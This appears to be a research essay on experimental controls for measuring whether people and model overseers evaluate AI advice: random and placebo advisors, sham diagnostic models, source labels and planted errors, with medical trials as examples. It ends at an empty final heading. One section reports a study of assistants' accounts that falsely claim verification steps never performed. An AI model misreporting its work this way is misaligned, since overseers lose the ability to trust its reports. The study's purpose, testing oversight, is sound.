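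A random number can be slightly useful as advice. If experimenters draw it from the range of plausible answers, moving toward it pulls wild guesses back toward the middle of that range. A participant who gives it a small positive weight is therefore not necessarily irrational.

If people in an oversight experiment would have moved just as far toward a number that carried no information, their movement toward real advice isn't evidence that they evaluated it. This is true whether or not the habit is sensible.

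### Announced and disguised random advice

An experimenter can tell people that the advice is random or present it as the output of a real system. If people shift their answers toward advice they were told is random, the likely causes are anchoring and any remaining suspicion that the number means something. Presenting the advice as real adds the belief that a competent advisor produced it. The difference in how far people shift between the two conditions therefore estimates deference.

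*Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) makes a similar comparison in four experiments, where people saw the same number framed either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. They gave the arbitrary anchor less weight, but it still moved their final judgments. How far they moved was related to their confidence only when the number was framed as advice, which suggests that they didn't regard the arbitrary number as informative. Experimenters could look for the same pattern. If people rely on an AI because they are unsure of their own answers, how far they move should depend on their confidence, whereas simple anchoring may occur regardless of confidence.

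The following invented results show how the comparison works. The first row is from a group that answers each question twice without seeing any advice. For each question, the experimenter draws a random number, keeps it hidden, and calculates the weight of advice as though the group had seen it.

| What people see | What the experimenter says | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Please answer again" | 0.05 |
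| A random number | "This number is random" | 0.15 |
| A random number | "This is the AI's estimate" | 0.35 |
| The real AI's estimate | "This is the AI's estimate" | 0.40 |

Of the total weight of 0.40, answering twice accounts for 0.05, seeing a number for 0.10, and believing that an AI produced it for 0.20. Only the remaining 0.05 depends on the AI's estimates being better than random ones. Without the first three rows, the whole 0.40 would look like a moderate response to good advice. The breakdown assumes that the effects add up and that the random and real estimates are about equally far from people's first answers.

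For yes-or-no questions, the experimenter can flip a coin to choose the advice. A bare "yes" or "no" chosen this way contains no faulty reasoning to find. If people still reject the wrong answers more often than the right ones, giving a d′ above zero, the difference must come from chance or from what they already knew or could work out from the case. Researchers can use this d′ as a baseline. If people do no better at rejecting a real advisor's errors on the same questions, there is little sign that the advisor's explanations helped them find its mistakes.

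Disguised random advice requires experimenters to deceive participants, who may see through the deception if the advice is absurd. Random numbers from a narrow range are more believable but also more likely to be nearly right by accident.

### Why one group should answer twice without advice

People often change an answer when they get a second chance, even without new information. They may notice a mistake or remember something. These changes can look like a response to advice, particularly when the first answer was extreme. Suppose someone guesses that a percentage is 90, sees the random number 50, and then changes the answer to 85. The weight of advice is −5/−40, or 0.125, even if the person ignored the number. Most numbers between 0 and 100 are below 90, so an extreme guess that moves toward the middle will usually move toward the advice too.

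A group that answers twice without advice shows how much answers can be expected to drift between attempts. It also gives a fair comparison for accuracy, since a second attempt may be better than the first even without advice. The study of physicians using CORA had no such group.

The group that never sees advice is also useful over a longer series of questions. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that receiving advice can improve people's first estimates on later questions. When this happens, a first answer no longer shows what someone would have said without the advisor, and an experimenter who looks only at changes from first to final answers will miss part of the benefit. Comparing first answers with those of the no-advice group can reveal it.

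A no-advice group doesn't always isolate the effect of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another person, and the researchers promised that there was no deception. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. However, people who got advice stated a preference before the conversation, while the control group decided only once. If stating a preference makes people reluctant to change it, that could have hidden an effect of the advice. A control group that also stated a preference first would have ruled this out.

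### Placebo systems raise expectations more than performance

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested a placebo system with word puzzles. Participants had 45 seconds to rearrange scrambled letters into an English word. Some participants believed that an AI was reading their heart rate and facial expression through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them. A short animation made it look as if the system was analysing the video, but no system adjusted the difficulty, and the experimenters didn't record the video.

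The first experiment recruited 369 people and analysed 255, after excluding those who failed comprehension questions or didn't do the task properly. It compared the webcam story, a simpler story in which the difficulty supposedly depended on how many mistakes people made, and no support. Only the simpler story raised people's expectations significantly. The groups solved 67.6%, 71.1% and 70.6% of the puzzles respectively, and these differences weren't significant.

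In the second experiment, each person did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed 75. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, with 64 people who had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace of the task to their stress. The table shows people's estimated and actual scores.

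| Experiment | Estimated score with sham AI | Estimated score without | Actual score with sham AI | Actual score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles (Kosch and colleagues) | 61% | 53% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Letters (Kloft and colleagues) | 71% | 65% | 90.1% | 89.4% |

The estimates for the word puzzles are from before the task, and those for the letters are averages from before and after it. In both experiments, people thought the AI improved their performance by several percentage points, but the real difference was less than one. In the puzzle experiment, people overestimated the benefit mainly because they were too pessimistic about working alone. They predicted their scores with the sham AI almost perfectly.

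Kosch and colleagues found no significant difference in puzzle scores, and their analysis favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by 7.7 to 1. Kloft and colleagues found that people were slightly more accurate with the sham AI switched on and responded 7 milliseconds faster (604 rather than 611). Practice sped people up more, by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the experiment.

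It isn't clear that belief caused even this small improvement. When the experimenters revealed the truth, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the system, while 27 said they had been suspicious and 10 said they hadn't believed in it. The effect on response times didn't vary with these answers, although it should have been weaker among the doubters if it depended on belief. Perhaps people simply concentrated harder when they read on the screen that a system was monitoring them, or perhaps they misreported their beliefs afterwards.

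Kosch and colleagues think expectations played a larger role, because people who expected more benefit from the sham AI also tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.28). But the experimenters didn't assign levels of expectation, so the correlation could have other causes. For example, people estimated how they would do on the second set of puzzles after finishing the first, so practice may have raised both the expectations and the performance of those who had the sham AI second.

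Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested the same idea with an ordinary computer mouse. They told 28 students that an AI was correcting their cursor movements, and in another round that a sensor was adjusting the mouse to their heart rate and sweating. They staged a small setup error to make the software look real. The students expected to do better with both versions, but their speed and accuracy in clicking on targets and their ratings of workload and usability didn't change. With 28 people, the experiment could reliably detect medium-sized effects but might have missed one as small as Kloft and colleagues reported.

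These results make it unlikely that expectations alone explain a large gain in accuracy like the one in the physician study, though this inference is tentative because identifying letters is very different from answering medical questions. Self-reports are much more vulnerable to expectations. In both of Kosch and colleagues' experiments, people who had expected the sham system to help still rated their performance with it more highly after using it. Participants who say that an oversight tool helped them might well have said the same about a tool that did nothing.

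Researchers rarely compare a working system with a sham one. Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library and found only four studies that had done so.

### Can a warning remove the effect?

One possible remedy is to tell people that the system isn't very good. Kloft and colleagues told about half of their participants that the AI was unreliable and risky, and that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. These participants still expected to do better with it, and their expectations didn't clearly differ from those of people who had read a glowing description. Kloft and colleagues call this an AI performance bias.

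Some participants may not have taken in the warning. In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The group without questions expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. The group with questions expected a difference of about three, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they were still mildly optimistic about their speed and overall performance.

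The follow-up measured only expectations, so it doesn't show whether warnings affect performance. But it gives experimenters a reason to test whether participants understood what they read about an advisor. Such a test also matters when advice is announced as random, since a participant who skips the announcement is in effect receiving disguised random advice.

### A sham system can change how people take risks

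A placebo might affect risk-taking as well as accuracy. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to play a card game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. Each card that players turn over may win or lose them points. The experimenters briefly showed the cards face up and then shuffled them. In one round, players wore what they believed was a brain-computer interface that played inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking and help them keep track of the cards. In the other round, the experimenters said that the device was off, but it played no sound in either round.

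Players took more risks with the supposed enhancement, but the increase depended on how much they expected it to help. The game was rigged. According to a summary by HIIT, a Finnish research institute, players almost never turned over a losing card, and most thought the system had improved their play. The nearly unbroken run of wins may have helped convince them.

The experiment was small, and its players had no advice to evaluate. Still, it raises the possibility that overseers who believe a second system is checking their work might approve doubtful cases more readily, even if that system does nothing. In an experiment where errors are rare, this could let through many more of the errors that matter with little effect on overall accuracy.

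### The same advice with a different label

Researchers can also keep real advice the same and change only its supposed source. Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited more than 1,100 people online for a series of such experiments. In the four main ones, 436 people answered two-choice questions by moving a slider, saw advice, and moved the slider again. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, which the experimenters sometimes shifted at random. They described it to everyone as 80% accurate. One group saw it next to an icon of a person, and the other next to an icon of a computer.

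| Task | People who thought AI would do better than humans | Gain in accuracy, human label | Gain in accuracy, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 67% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Identifying a US city | 62% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Guessing someone's income level | 66% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Spotting sarcasm | 20% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

On the first three tasks, where most people thought AI would do better, they changed their answers more often when the advice had an AI label. For sarcasm, most people thought humans would do better, and the human label had more influence. When people did change an answer, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two labels in how far they moved it.

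For paintings, the AI label added 4.7 points, although the advice was identical. That is several times the difference that Kloft and colleagues found with a sham AI that gave no answers. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a larger difference makes sense when people are given answers. Believing that an AI is involved does little to improve people's own performance, but it can lead them to adopt more of the answers they are offered, which helps when most of those answers are right and would do harm if most were wrong. Because the same label appears beside right and wrong answers, it doesn't help people tell them apart.

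Other label experiments have given mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that people often find a message less persuasive when it carries an AI label. In one study it covers, people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites an experiment in which judges adjusted less toward information described as statistical than toward the same information described as human. Hütter and Fiedler found no difference between human and computer labels. If labels work through people's beliefs about who is good at the task, as Vodrahalli and colleagues argue, their effect may vary by task.

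People's ratings of advice can also differ from their behaviour. In the charity experiment, people preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither affected their donations. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that the effects of the label and the writing style on people's evaluations were roughly additive, with no sign that one changed the other. These two results are useful for designing experiments, but they don't show that anyone would follow the advice.

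### Plausible errors

Random and placebo advisors can't be used to test whether an overseer would notice a plausible mistake. A placebo gives the overseer no answer to reject, and if the overseer has been told that the advice is random, they can dismiss it without looking at the case.

Disguised random advice is a harder test, because people have to decide for themselves whether to believe it. But much of it will conflict with things they already know. Anyone with a rough idea of geography can reject an estimate that two neighbouring towns are 8,000 kilometres apart. A capable advisor's wrong answer may be close to the truth or follow from reasoning that is sound except for one step. The doctor whose AI advisor relied on a two-year-old kidney test would have to compare the test's date with the rest of the patient's file. How well she resists random advice may not predict whether she would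 notice the old date.

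## Sham advisors that look real but have the useful part removed

Surgeons sometimes test an operation against a sham operation, in which patients get the anaesthetic and the incision but not the repair. If patients who get the real operation do better, the repair itself probably helped. A sham AI advisor works the same way, because it looks like the real advisor but lacks the useful part.

Researchers have to choose which component to remove before they build the sham. To find out whether a model's correct detections help, they need a sham that raises false alarms but detects nothing. To find out whether explanations help, they should keep the real answers and replace only the explanations. For a fair comparison, everything else should match:

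- The output should look the same and contain the same amount of detail.
- It should arrive after the same delay and at the same point in the overseer's work.
- The sham should raise false alarms as often as the real system does.
- Those false alarms should be about as convincing as the real system's.

The rate of false alarms matters even if nobody suspects a sham. False alarms take time to check, and people sometimes believe them. If only the real system raised them, comparing it with the sham would mix the benefit of its correct detections with the harm from its false alarms.

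### A sham model for finding brain aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one that bursts in the brain can kill. Radiologists look for aneurysms on CT angiography, a scan that shows the blood vessels, but they often miss small ones. IDEAL is a Chinese trial of an AI model that marks suspected aneurysms. Shi, Hu and colleagues set out its design in *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (2024), before recruitment began, and planned to enrol 6,450 patients at 25 hospitals. Software randomly assigns each patient's scan to the real model or a sham, and neither the patient nor the radiologists know which.

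Shi and colleagues developed the real and sham models on the same 16,422 scans, but designed the sham to find almost no aneurysms while raising false alarms about as often as the real one. They couldn't just delete the real model's correct marks, because in a live trial nobody knows yet which marks are correct.

The table shows how well the two models matched, first on the scans Shi and colleagues used for validation, and then in a separate experiment with radiologists that Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran before the trial and reported in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*. Sensitivity, in the medical sense rather than d′, is the share of patients with an aneurysm in whom the model finds one. Specificity is the share of patients without an aneurysm in whom the model finds none.

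| Scans | Measure | Real model | Sham model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,810 validation scans | Sensitivity | 93% | 2% |
| 1,810 validation scans | Specificity | 79% | 80% |
| 300 scans read by radiologists | Sensitivity | 96% | 0% |
| 300 scans read by radiologists | Specificity | 82% | 76% |

The real model and the sham had almost equal false-alarm rates on the validation scans, but on the 300 scans the rates were 18% for the real model and 24% for the sham. A mismatch like this could make the real model look slightly better than it is.

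### How the display hides the sham

A radiologist who saw all of the sham's marks would soon notice that it overlooked obvious aneurysms. IDEAL avoids this through the order of work:

1. A junior radiologist reads the scan without AI and enters the position of every aneurysm they find.
2. The software compares those positions with the model's marks and displays only the marks that the radiologist doesn't already have.
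3. The junior radiologist accepts or rejects each additional mark.
4. A senior radiologist, who sees the same display, reviews and releases the report.

If the junior radiologist finds an aneurysm, nothing appears whether the model agrees or has overlooked it. This hides the sham's inability to detect aneurysms, and radiologists never learn whether the model confirmed their findings.

A sham can't perfectly imitate a real model that works, because the real one makes more correct suggestions. Shi and colleagues expected about 12% of patients to have an aneurysm, and expected radiologists with the sham to find 65% of those. Suppose junior radiologists working alone do equally well, and the real model is as good on the aneurysms they miss as on any others. In 1,000 scans, the real model would then make about 39 correct extra suggestions and 185 false ones, while the sham would make about one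 correct suggestion and 176 false ones. False suggestions would therefore barely help a radiologist tell the models apart, but a correct extra suggestion would nearly always come from the real model. This probably does little harm, since the radiologist has to recognise the aneurysm before drawing that conclusion.

A bigger drawback is that the same radiologists see output from both models. On these figures, 17% of the real model's suggestions would be correct, but only 10% of all the suggestions radiologists see during the trial would be. Radiologists may learn to dismiss suggestions more readily than they would in ordinary use, and the trial would then understate the real model's benefit.

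### The sham slightly worsened radiologists' performance

In the earlier experiment, 28 radiologists each read 300 scans, 50 of which showed an aneurysm, for a total of 1,400 chances to find one. Working alone, the radiologists succeeded 823 times, or 58.8%. After seeing the sham's suggestions, they missed 44 aneurysms they had found before and found seven they had missed, which lowered their sensitivity to 56.1%. Their sensitivity with the real model was about 77%, 20.7 percentage points higher than with the sham.

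Performance fell by 2.6 points with the sham (95% confidence interval −3.8 to −1.4), which was within the five-point margin Shi and colleagues had set in advance. They conclude that the sham didn't compromise performance, but it probably did some harm, because the interval excludes zero and ordinary inconsistency between readings would be unlikely to produce 44 losses and only seven gains. Some radiologists may have given up a correct finding because the AI hadn't marked it. IDEAL's display should prevent that kind of deference, since it doesn't show whether the model's answer matched the user's.

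Specificity was also 2.6 points lower with the sham than without AI. It was the same with the real model as with the sham, so the real model's false alarms presumably lowered specificity by a similar amount. A comparison between the two models can't detect that drop because it occurs in both groups. IDEAL's two main outcomes are whether the real model raises sensitivity and whether it avoids lowering specificity by more than five points. The specificity test is easier to pass against this sham than against radiologists working alone.

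The choice of control depends on the question. A comparison with the sham measures how much the model's correct detections contribute. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model also needs a comparison with no AI, which in this experiment would have shown sensitivity rising by about 18 points and specificity falling by about 2.6.

The same research centre is now running a trial of that kind, called IDEAL 2. Tundra Space's registry listing, *Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trial of AI-Assisted CTA Detection for Intracranial Aneurysms*, describes more than 72 regional hospitals moving in stages from standard human diagnosis to diagnosis with the AI. Syfrah (2025), a site that reproduces registry records, gives the start date as October 2025. Radiologists in the trial will know when they have the AI, so the results will include any effect of that knowledge.

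### Is it acceptable to give patients a useless model?

When a sham is used in live care, some patients' scans go to a model designed not to help. Shi and colleagues argue that this adds no risk compared with routine reading. The procedure does protect patients, because a radiologist first reads every scan without AI, a second one checks the report, and difficult cases can go to a meeting. But the sham can still cause a radiologist to report an aneurysm that isn't there, which may lead to further tests. Participating hospitals also had to switch off any other aneurysm-detection software, so patients at hospitals that already used such software could lose a working tool.

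Patients in the sham group also go without the real model. If it raises sensitivity from 65% to 75%, as Shi and colleagues assumed, it would find an aneurysm in about 39 more of the 387 affected patients expected in each group. It is uncertain whether those patients would be better off, because doctors disagree about whether to repair small aneurysms that haven't burst, and repair carries its own risks. This uncertainty is the best ethical argument for the trial, and it is why Shi and colleagues plan to follow patients for 12 months, recording treatment, complications, strokes, deaths, quality of life and costs.

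As a safety rule, the protocol also has researchers compare each hospital's reporting rates for aneurysms, narrowed or blocked arteries, and tumours with those from the previous three months. If the rates fall by more than 5%, the trial stops at that hospital until they find the reason. This is a poor check for missed aneurysms. An average participating hospital scans about 250 patients a month and would expect to find aneurysms in about 30, so a relative fall of 5% is only one or two patients and could easily happen by chance. If the rule instead means five percentage points, a hospital could miss more than a third of its aneurysms without triggering it.

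Shi and colleagues expected to finish recruiting in May 2025. The registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2023) still listed the trial as recruiting at 21 hospitals in October 2025 and gave July 2026 as the estimated date for completing the main measurements. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

### Switching the AI off in plain view

Most trials of medical AI use a simpler control and withhold the AI. Bercean, Birhala and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, at a Romanian hospital where radiologists estimated the percentage of each patient's lungs affected by COVID-19. For a random half of patients, the radiologists saw the AI's estimate and a coloured map of the affected areas. For the rest, they saw a notice that AI assistance was off.

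Across 76 patients, radiologists overestimated the damage by 9.5 percentage points on average without the AI and by 1.0 with it. The AI's estimates were clearly useful, but the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists checked them. The estimates were typically off by about four points, so radiologists who copied every one without checking would also have removed most of the overestimation.

Knowing whether the AI was on may also have changed how the radiologists worked. People sometimes behave differently because they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). In the months before the trial, when the hospital already had the software, its radiologists overestimated by 7.3 points on average, much closer to the trial's result without AI than with it. Perhaps the trial encouraged radiologists to use a tool that many had been ignoring, although the patients were different and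 use of the software may have spread in the meantime.

A sham could help separate these explanations. Researchers could show some radiologists a map and percentage from a different patient's scan, using stored scans so that no patient is at risk. If the radiologists' estimates moved just as far toward the wrong patient's percentage, they were probably copying the number.

### Checking whether people saw through the sham

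Researchers can test a disguise by asking participants which version they think they had. Bang's blinding index summarises the answers for each group:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, −1 means everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 means right and wrong guesses were equally common. Researchers usually treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as a sign of good blinding.

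The index is easier to interpret when both groups are considered together. In an invented example, 60% of people in each group guess that they had the real system, 20% guess the sham and 20% don't know. The index is 0.4 in the real group and −0.4 in the sham group. Both values fall outside the usual range, but the two groups gave the same answers, so people evidently couldn't tell the systems apart. A better warning that people could tell them apart is a sum of the two values well above zero.

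Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, used the index without a sham. Three senior radiologists reviewed 1,519 sets of images and diagnoses from newborns' brain scans and guessed whether an AI or a junior radiologist had prepared each set. They were right 407 times, wrong 378 times and unsure 734 times. Lin and colleagues report an index of 0.007 for the AI's work and −0.031 for the junior radiologists'. The totals fit +0.031 better under the formula above, so the sign for the second group may be reversed. Either way, the index is close to zero, and the senior radiologists were right in only 52% of the cases where they made a guess.

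The senior radiologists changed 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of the junior radiologists', and about 98% of their final diagnoses were right in both groups. Because of the blinding, they couldn't tell whose work they were reviewing, so distrust of junior colleagues can't explain the extra corrections.

IDEAL also plans to use Bang's index. If the real model works, its correct suggestions will help radiologists guess which model they had, so a positive index could mean either that the model is good or that the sham is unconvincing. Asking radiologists to guess from scans with only false suggestions would help separate these explanations, because they should then do no better than chance unless the two models' mistakes look different.

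### Deception and believability

Researchers can use a sham without lying to participants. They can say that some of the advice will come from a sham without saying which, as doctors do in drug trials. However, this may make participants more suspicious of all the advice.

Some researchers prefer a cover story. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of chest X-rays, the experimenters told radiologists that they were trying out several AI programs. There were no programs, and one of the researchers had chosen every result. This gave the researchers complete control over which results were wrong, and it endangered no one because the radiologists' answers didn't affect patients' treatment.

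Other designs build trust in the AI before testing it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* first showed nine readers five correct AI findings. This may keep people from dismissing a sham at once, but it also encourages deference. The results also come from people who have just seen the AI succeed five times in a row, which may not be typical.

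People who join a study on false pretences haven't fully consented to it, so experimenters should explain the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. This debriefing matters particularly for professionals, who might otherwise return to work with a mistaken idea of a real product's reliability. Experimenters can also use it to ask whether participants believed the story, as Kloft and colleagues did.

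Patients also have a claim to know that AI is involved. In IDEAL, they give written consent to a trial involving AI and can choose ordinary care instead. *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China* describes a design that keeps patients from learning about the AI. Their consent forms describe "a study to improve influenza diagnosis", and doctors in the control group don't know that the model exists. This prevents expectations from affecting the results, but it withholds a fact that some patients would consider important. A sham would have achieved much of the same blinding while allowing researchers to mention the AI.

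Shams are harder to build for advisors that write free text. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of a language model in real consultations, reports that researchers couldn't blind clinicians because one group used the model directly. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians also knew whether they had help. A sham language model would have to write convincing advice about each patient without being useful, and convincing bad advice could be dangerous in a real clinic. Simulated consultations avoid that danger, so researchers could use them to test a sham that gives only sound, generic advice, such as a reminder to ask about current medicines.

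### Explanations with nothing behind them

Researchers can also keep an advisor's answers but replace its explanations with placebic ones, which have the form of a reason but contain no information about how the system reached its answer. An example is "we recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it for you." Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in 2019 with an app that recommended meals, and people reported about as much trust as they did with real explanations. This doesn't show that they would have followed bad recommendations.

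For explanations that highlight parts of a text, the equivalent control highlights words at random. Lai and Tan used this control in a 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Schemmer and colleagues' later experiment on the same kind of task had no group with random highlights, so it can't show why highlighting seemed to help. The particular words highlighted might have helped, or people might have read any marked-up review more carefully.

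### False claims of having checked

AI systems increasingly describe the steps they took to reach an answer, and these descriptions may include checks that never happened. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (September 2026) tested how such claims affect overseers. Their audit used five language models as overseers instead of people.

In each of 19 tasks, a user asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, some customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, and had to accept or reject it. The recommended restaurant either met every criterion or failed exactly one. Chen and colleagues then varied the assistant's account of its work:

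- No account.
- A summary in four steps.
- A longer account that claimed to check each criterion in turn.
- The longer account plus a claim to have re-examined one particular criterion. In the wrong recommendations, this was the criterion that the restaurant failed.

A template generated all the accounts, so no assistant had checked anything. In half of the trials, each review named the restaurant it described. The other trials left out the names, which made the reviews hard to use.

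Across 4,551 judgments, the elaborate accounts didn't cause the overseers to miss errors. They rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations when there was no account and 100% when there was a false claim of re-examination. But three of the models also rejected many more correct recommendations:

| Overseer | Unnamed reviews, no account | Unnamed reviews, re-examination claim | Named reviews, no account | Named reviews, re-examination claim |
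|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed much less. False rejections rose from 22% to 30% for one and from 26% to 37% for the other with unnamed reviews, and neither showed a clear trend.

Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed accounts make overseers more inclined to reject recommendations (a lower c) without making them worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (d′). This fits the pooled results, where c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 and d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, but not the results for Qwen, the most affected model. With unnamed reviews, Qwen rejected 96% of correct recommendations and all the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Its rates imply that d′ fell from about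 2.2 to 0.7.

They also point out that 98% of the rejections of wrong recommendations named the criterion the restaurant failed. With unnamed reviews, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same reviews appeared with the right and wrong recommendations. A complaint about high prices at an unidentified restaurant could therefore be used to reject either. The results with named reviews are more convincing. For example, when Gemma had no account to read, it rejected only 5% of correct recommendations and still caught nearly every error.

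The more elaborate accounts were longer and contained more claims of checking, so it isn't clear which feature made the models suspicious. Chen and colleagues think the claims matter more than the length, partly because the longest account didn't cause the most false rejections. But that account also contained the most claims, so this counts against their explanation too. They could test the explanation with another sham account of equal length that describes the restaurants without claiming to have checked anything.

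A more important limit on the near-perfect detection is that the review exposing each error was always on the screen. The audit therefore shows only that false claims of checking don't make these models ignore evidence in front of them. Such claims are more worrying when the overseer can't see the evidence and must decide whether to trust the advisor. People may also react differently from models. The physicians using CORA deferred more readily when a citation seemed to support its answer, whereas the models in this audit became more suspicious as the assistant claimed to have done more work.

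## Advisors with planted errors

The wrong restaurant recommendations in that audit were planted errors. Planting errors lets researchers choose which answers are wrong. It also saves them from waiting for the system to fail on its own, which takes longer as AI models improve.

### Real errors are becoming too rare to study

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases once with an AI model's prediction and once without, four weeks apart. They were right 83.2% of the time without the AI and 91.7% with it. The model's prediction was wrong in only 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with the AI. Every pathologist read every case, so those 120 diagnoses probably came from just 15 cases.

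The pathologists' diagnoses matched the model's error in 93 of the 120. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist also got the case wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it. The model's errors evidently fell on cases that people find hard too, so most of the matches are not clear evidence of deference.

To test whether people resist being misled, researchers need cases where the person was right without help and the AI was wrong. At most 39 of the 5,264 diagnoses were such cases. The 12 diagnoses that went from right to wrong when the pathologist adopted an AI error are hard to interpret, because people sometimes reach a different diagnosis when they see a case again. Another 20 went from right to wrong without the pathologist adopting an AI error.

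At this error rate, a pathologist would have to read about 2,200 cases to encounter 50 wrong predictions. An experimenter who plants errors can include 50 in a few hundred cases, or even in 100.

### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences led in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference materials and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

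Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them.

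| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score gives credit for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. But in the registry record that Syfrah reproduces, last updated in August 2025, the top diagnosis earns up to 18 points and each other item at most one. The April 2025 registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis only two points. Under the 18-point weighting, the two measures in the table largely measure the same thing.

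These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of each error. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the raw gap on the other three was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors couldn't mislead the rest, so the gap among those who consulted it may have been about 33 points.

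### Harm from bad advice or loss of good advice?

Even if one of these physicians spots every planted error and ignores the advice, she may still do worse than a physician who got correct advice, because she has to rely on her own knowledge and reference materials. The trial could therefore have found a gap between the groups even if everyone had detected every error.

A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from the flawed advice lowering scores. Under the assumption above, physicians scored about 85% on the three affected cases with good advice and 62% with flawed advice. The table shows how the interpretation depends on what they would have scored without AI.

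| Score without AI (hypothetical) | Benefit of good advice that was lost | Harm compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 points | 23 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 13 points |
| 62% | 23 points | 0 points |
| 43% | 42 points | −19 points (flawed advice was better than none) |

The last row comes from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which reports an earlier trial in Pakistan. In that trial, 58 physicians completed up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If the Lahore physicians would also have scored 43% alone, the loss of good advice would more than explain the whole gap, which is possible because a recommendation with one error can still contain useful information. But the group with AI in the earlier trial scored much lower than the Lahore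 group with unmodified advice, so the cases or the grading probably differed, and 43% may be far too low.

The Lahore trial shows that physicians do considerably worse when an AI they can consult gives flawed recommendations instead of its usual ones. This matters to a hospital that already uses the AI. The trial doesn't show that the hospital would be better off without the AI, or how often physicians fail to notice errors.

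A follow-up trial uses ChatGPT-5.1 and again puts errors into half the recommendations for six cases. According to its registration, which Syfrah also reproduces, the trial tests a "nudge" that combines information about the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Both groups receive AI advice, so the comparison can show whether the nudge helps but not whether flawed advice is worse than none. If low-confidence colours appear mostly beside planted errors, physicians could do better by following the colours without examining the recommendations. A control group shown the same colours in random order would test for this.

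### Experiments that measured unaided performance

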